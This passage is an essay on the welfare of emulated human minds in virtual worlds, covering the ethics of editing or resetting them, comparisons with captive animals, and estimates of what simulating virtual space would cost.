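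Editing motives raises an ethical problem even if it works. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company edits her goals, erases her memories when she makes unwanted choices, and keeps copies of her in closed virtual worlds without their knowledge. They argue that treating a human this way would be grossly wrong, and that doing the same to an emulation with a comparable mind is no better.

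They discuss how developers might make AI safe, but a company that wanted contented workers could use the same methods. In the story, Emma does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is back from a pleasant holiday. An operator could make her believe she had taken a holiday without paying for one.

The company also resets Emma to earlier states. If an operator did this every evening, the same room would seem new to her every morning, and she might sincerely report that she was never bored. Her contentment would be poor evidence that the room was good enough, just as a motionless mouse is not necessarily well because it doesn't pace. Novelty is therefore worth having only if people can also remember what came before.

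An emulated man who asked an engineer to reduce his restlessness would be more like a patient who chooses to take medication. He would need to understand the change and be able to reverse it. His consent would still justify very little if his only alternative were to remain restless in a small world for ever.

Operators might avoid editing anyone's mind by scanning only people who already liked a quiet, settled life and making many copies of those who coped best. Farmed mink may have undergone similar selection. But a person who was happy in one place at forty might feel differently after another two hundred years there.

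### Remembering a wider world

An emulation made from an adult's brain would remember streets, coasts and journeys from before the scan. If a small world causes harm through frustration, those memories should make it harder to bear, as with an animal caught in the wild as an adult. If the harm comes from impaired development, having grown up in a richer environment should help.

Linssen and Lemmens also mention emulations that would develop from a simulated embryo. These would be more like captive-born animals. A person who had never known a wider world might not miss it, but growing up in a small, unchanging one might still limit how their mind developed. Being content as a child would therefore be weak evidence that their world was adequate.

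The comparison with wild-caught animals supports giving adult emulations a larger or more varied world, but not necessarily one on the scale of their ancestors' landscapes. Someone scanned after a life in one city would compare a virtual world with that city, not with an African landscape of 100,000 years ago. A long-distance sailor might need far more space than a hunter-gatherer had, and a monk far less.

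Memory could make adjusting to a virtual world easier as well as harder. Unlike a captured bear, a volunteer could know before the scan what the world would be like, and could tell its designers which places mattered most. Much of what the volunteer missed might be particular people, and a larger world would not replace them.

### What virtual space would cost

An operator might give emulated people large worlds simply because simulating the space takes little computing. The economist Robin Hanson has predicted what a society of emulated workers would be like, and in an online exchange about his predictions, one side argued that luxury costs little because a dirty hut takes as much computing to simulate as a vast mansion. On this view, operators would gladly spend 0.1% more on running a brain to improve its surroundings if the worker's productivity rose by more than that.

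The reply was that detail is expensive, so poorer emulations might live in palaces that looked, felt and smelled slightly wrong. It is not clear, though, that the level of detail an extra 0.1% could buy would be unpleasant. A mansion has many more rooms than a hut, but the computer has to simulate in detail only the room its occupant is in. Somebody would still have to design and store the other rooms, and even the most expensive video games cannot offer endless ready-made surroundings.

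Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in a model of a mouse brain needs roughly 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At the same rates, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would need at least 26 quadrillion calculations a second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (1,300 to 2,600 terabytes) of memory.

Storing a landscape of 175 km² as a grid of 10 cm squares, with 100 bytes per square, would take 1.75 terabytes, or about 0.1% of the memory for the brain. With 1 cm squares, it would take 175 terabytes, or 7–14%. The ten small places would need only 0.4 terabytes at that resolution.

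An empty plain would need almost no memory, because the computer could repeat one patch of grass, but the repetition would also make it dull. Drawing it could take more work than storing it, since a person standing on flat ground can see about 4.7 km in every direction, an area of 68 km². But distant ground needs little detail, and hills or walls would hide much of it.

These estimates support the view that a large area takes few resources to simulate, at least for simple countryside. A zoo that buys more land for polar bears has less money for everything else, but an operator can add a large, simple landscape to a varied world and give up very little. Even a small chance that people would miss open country is therefore a good reason to provide it, although the evidence that they need it is weak.

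Low cost does not guarantee that everyone would benefit. Linssen and Koene warn that only the wealthy might afford the best emulations, although competition between providers could bring prices down. The same could happen with virtual worlds. An operator who cared only about productivity would also have no reason to improve a world once further improvements stopped making its workers more productive.

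Continuing novelty could take much more work to provide than area, particularly for emulations that run fast. Ars Technica mentions speeds a million times faster than a human brain. Even at a thousand times human speed, an emulated person would live through a month in about 44 minutes, so replacing one place every month of that person's life would require a new one every 44 minutes. Human designers could not keep up, but emulated designers running at the same speed could. Building places for one another would also give them some of the challenge and control that a ready-made world might lack.
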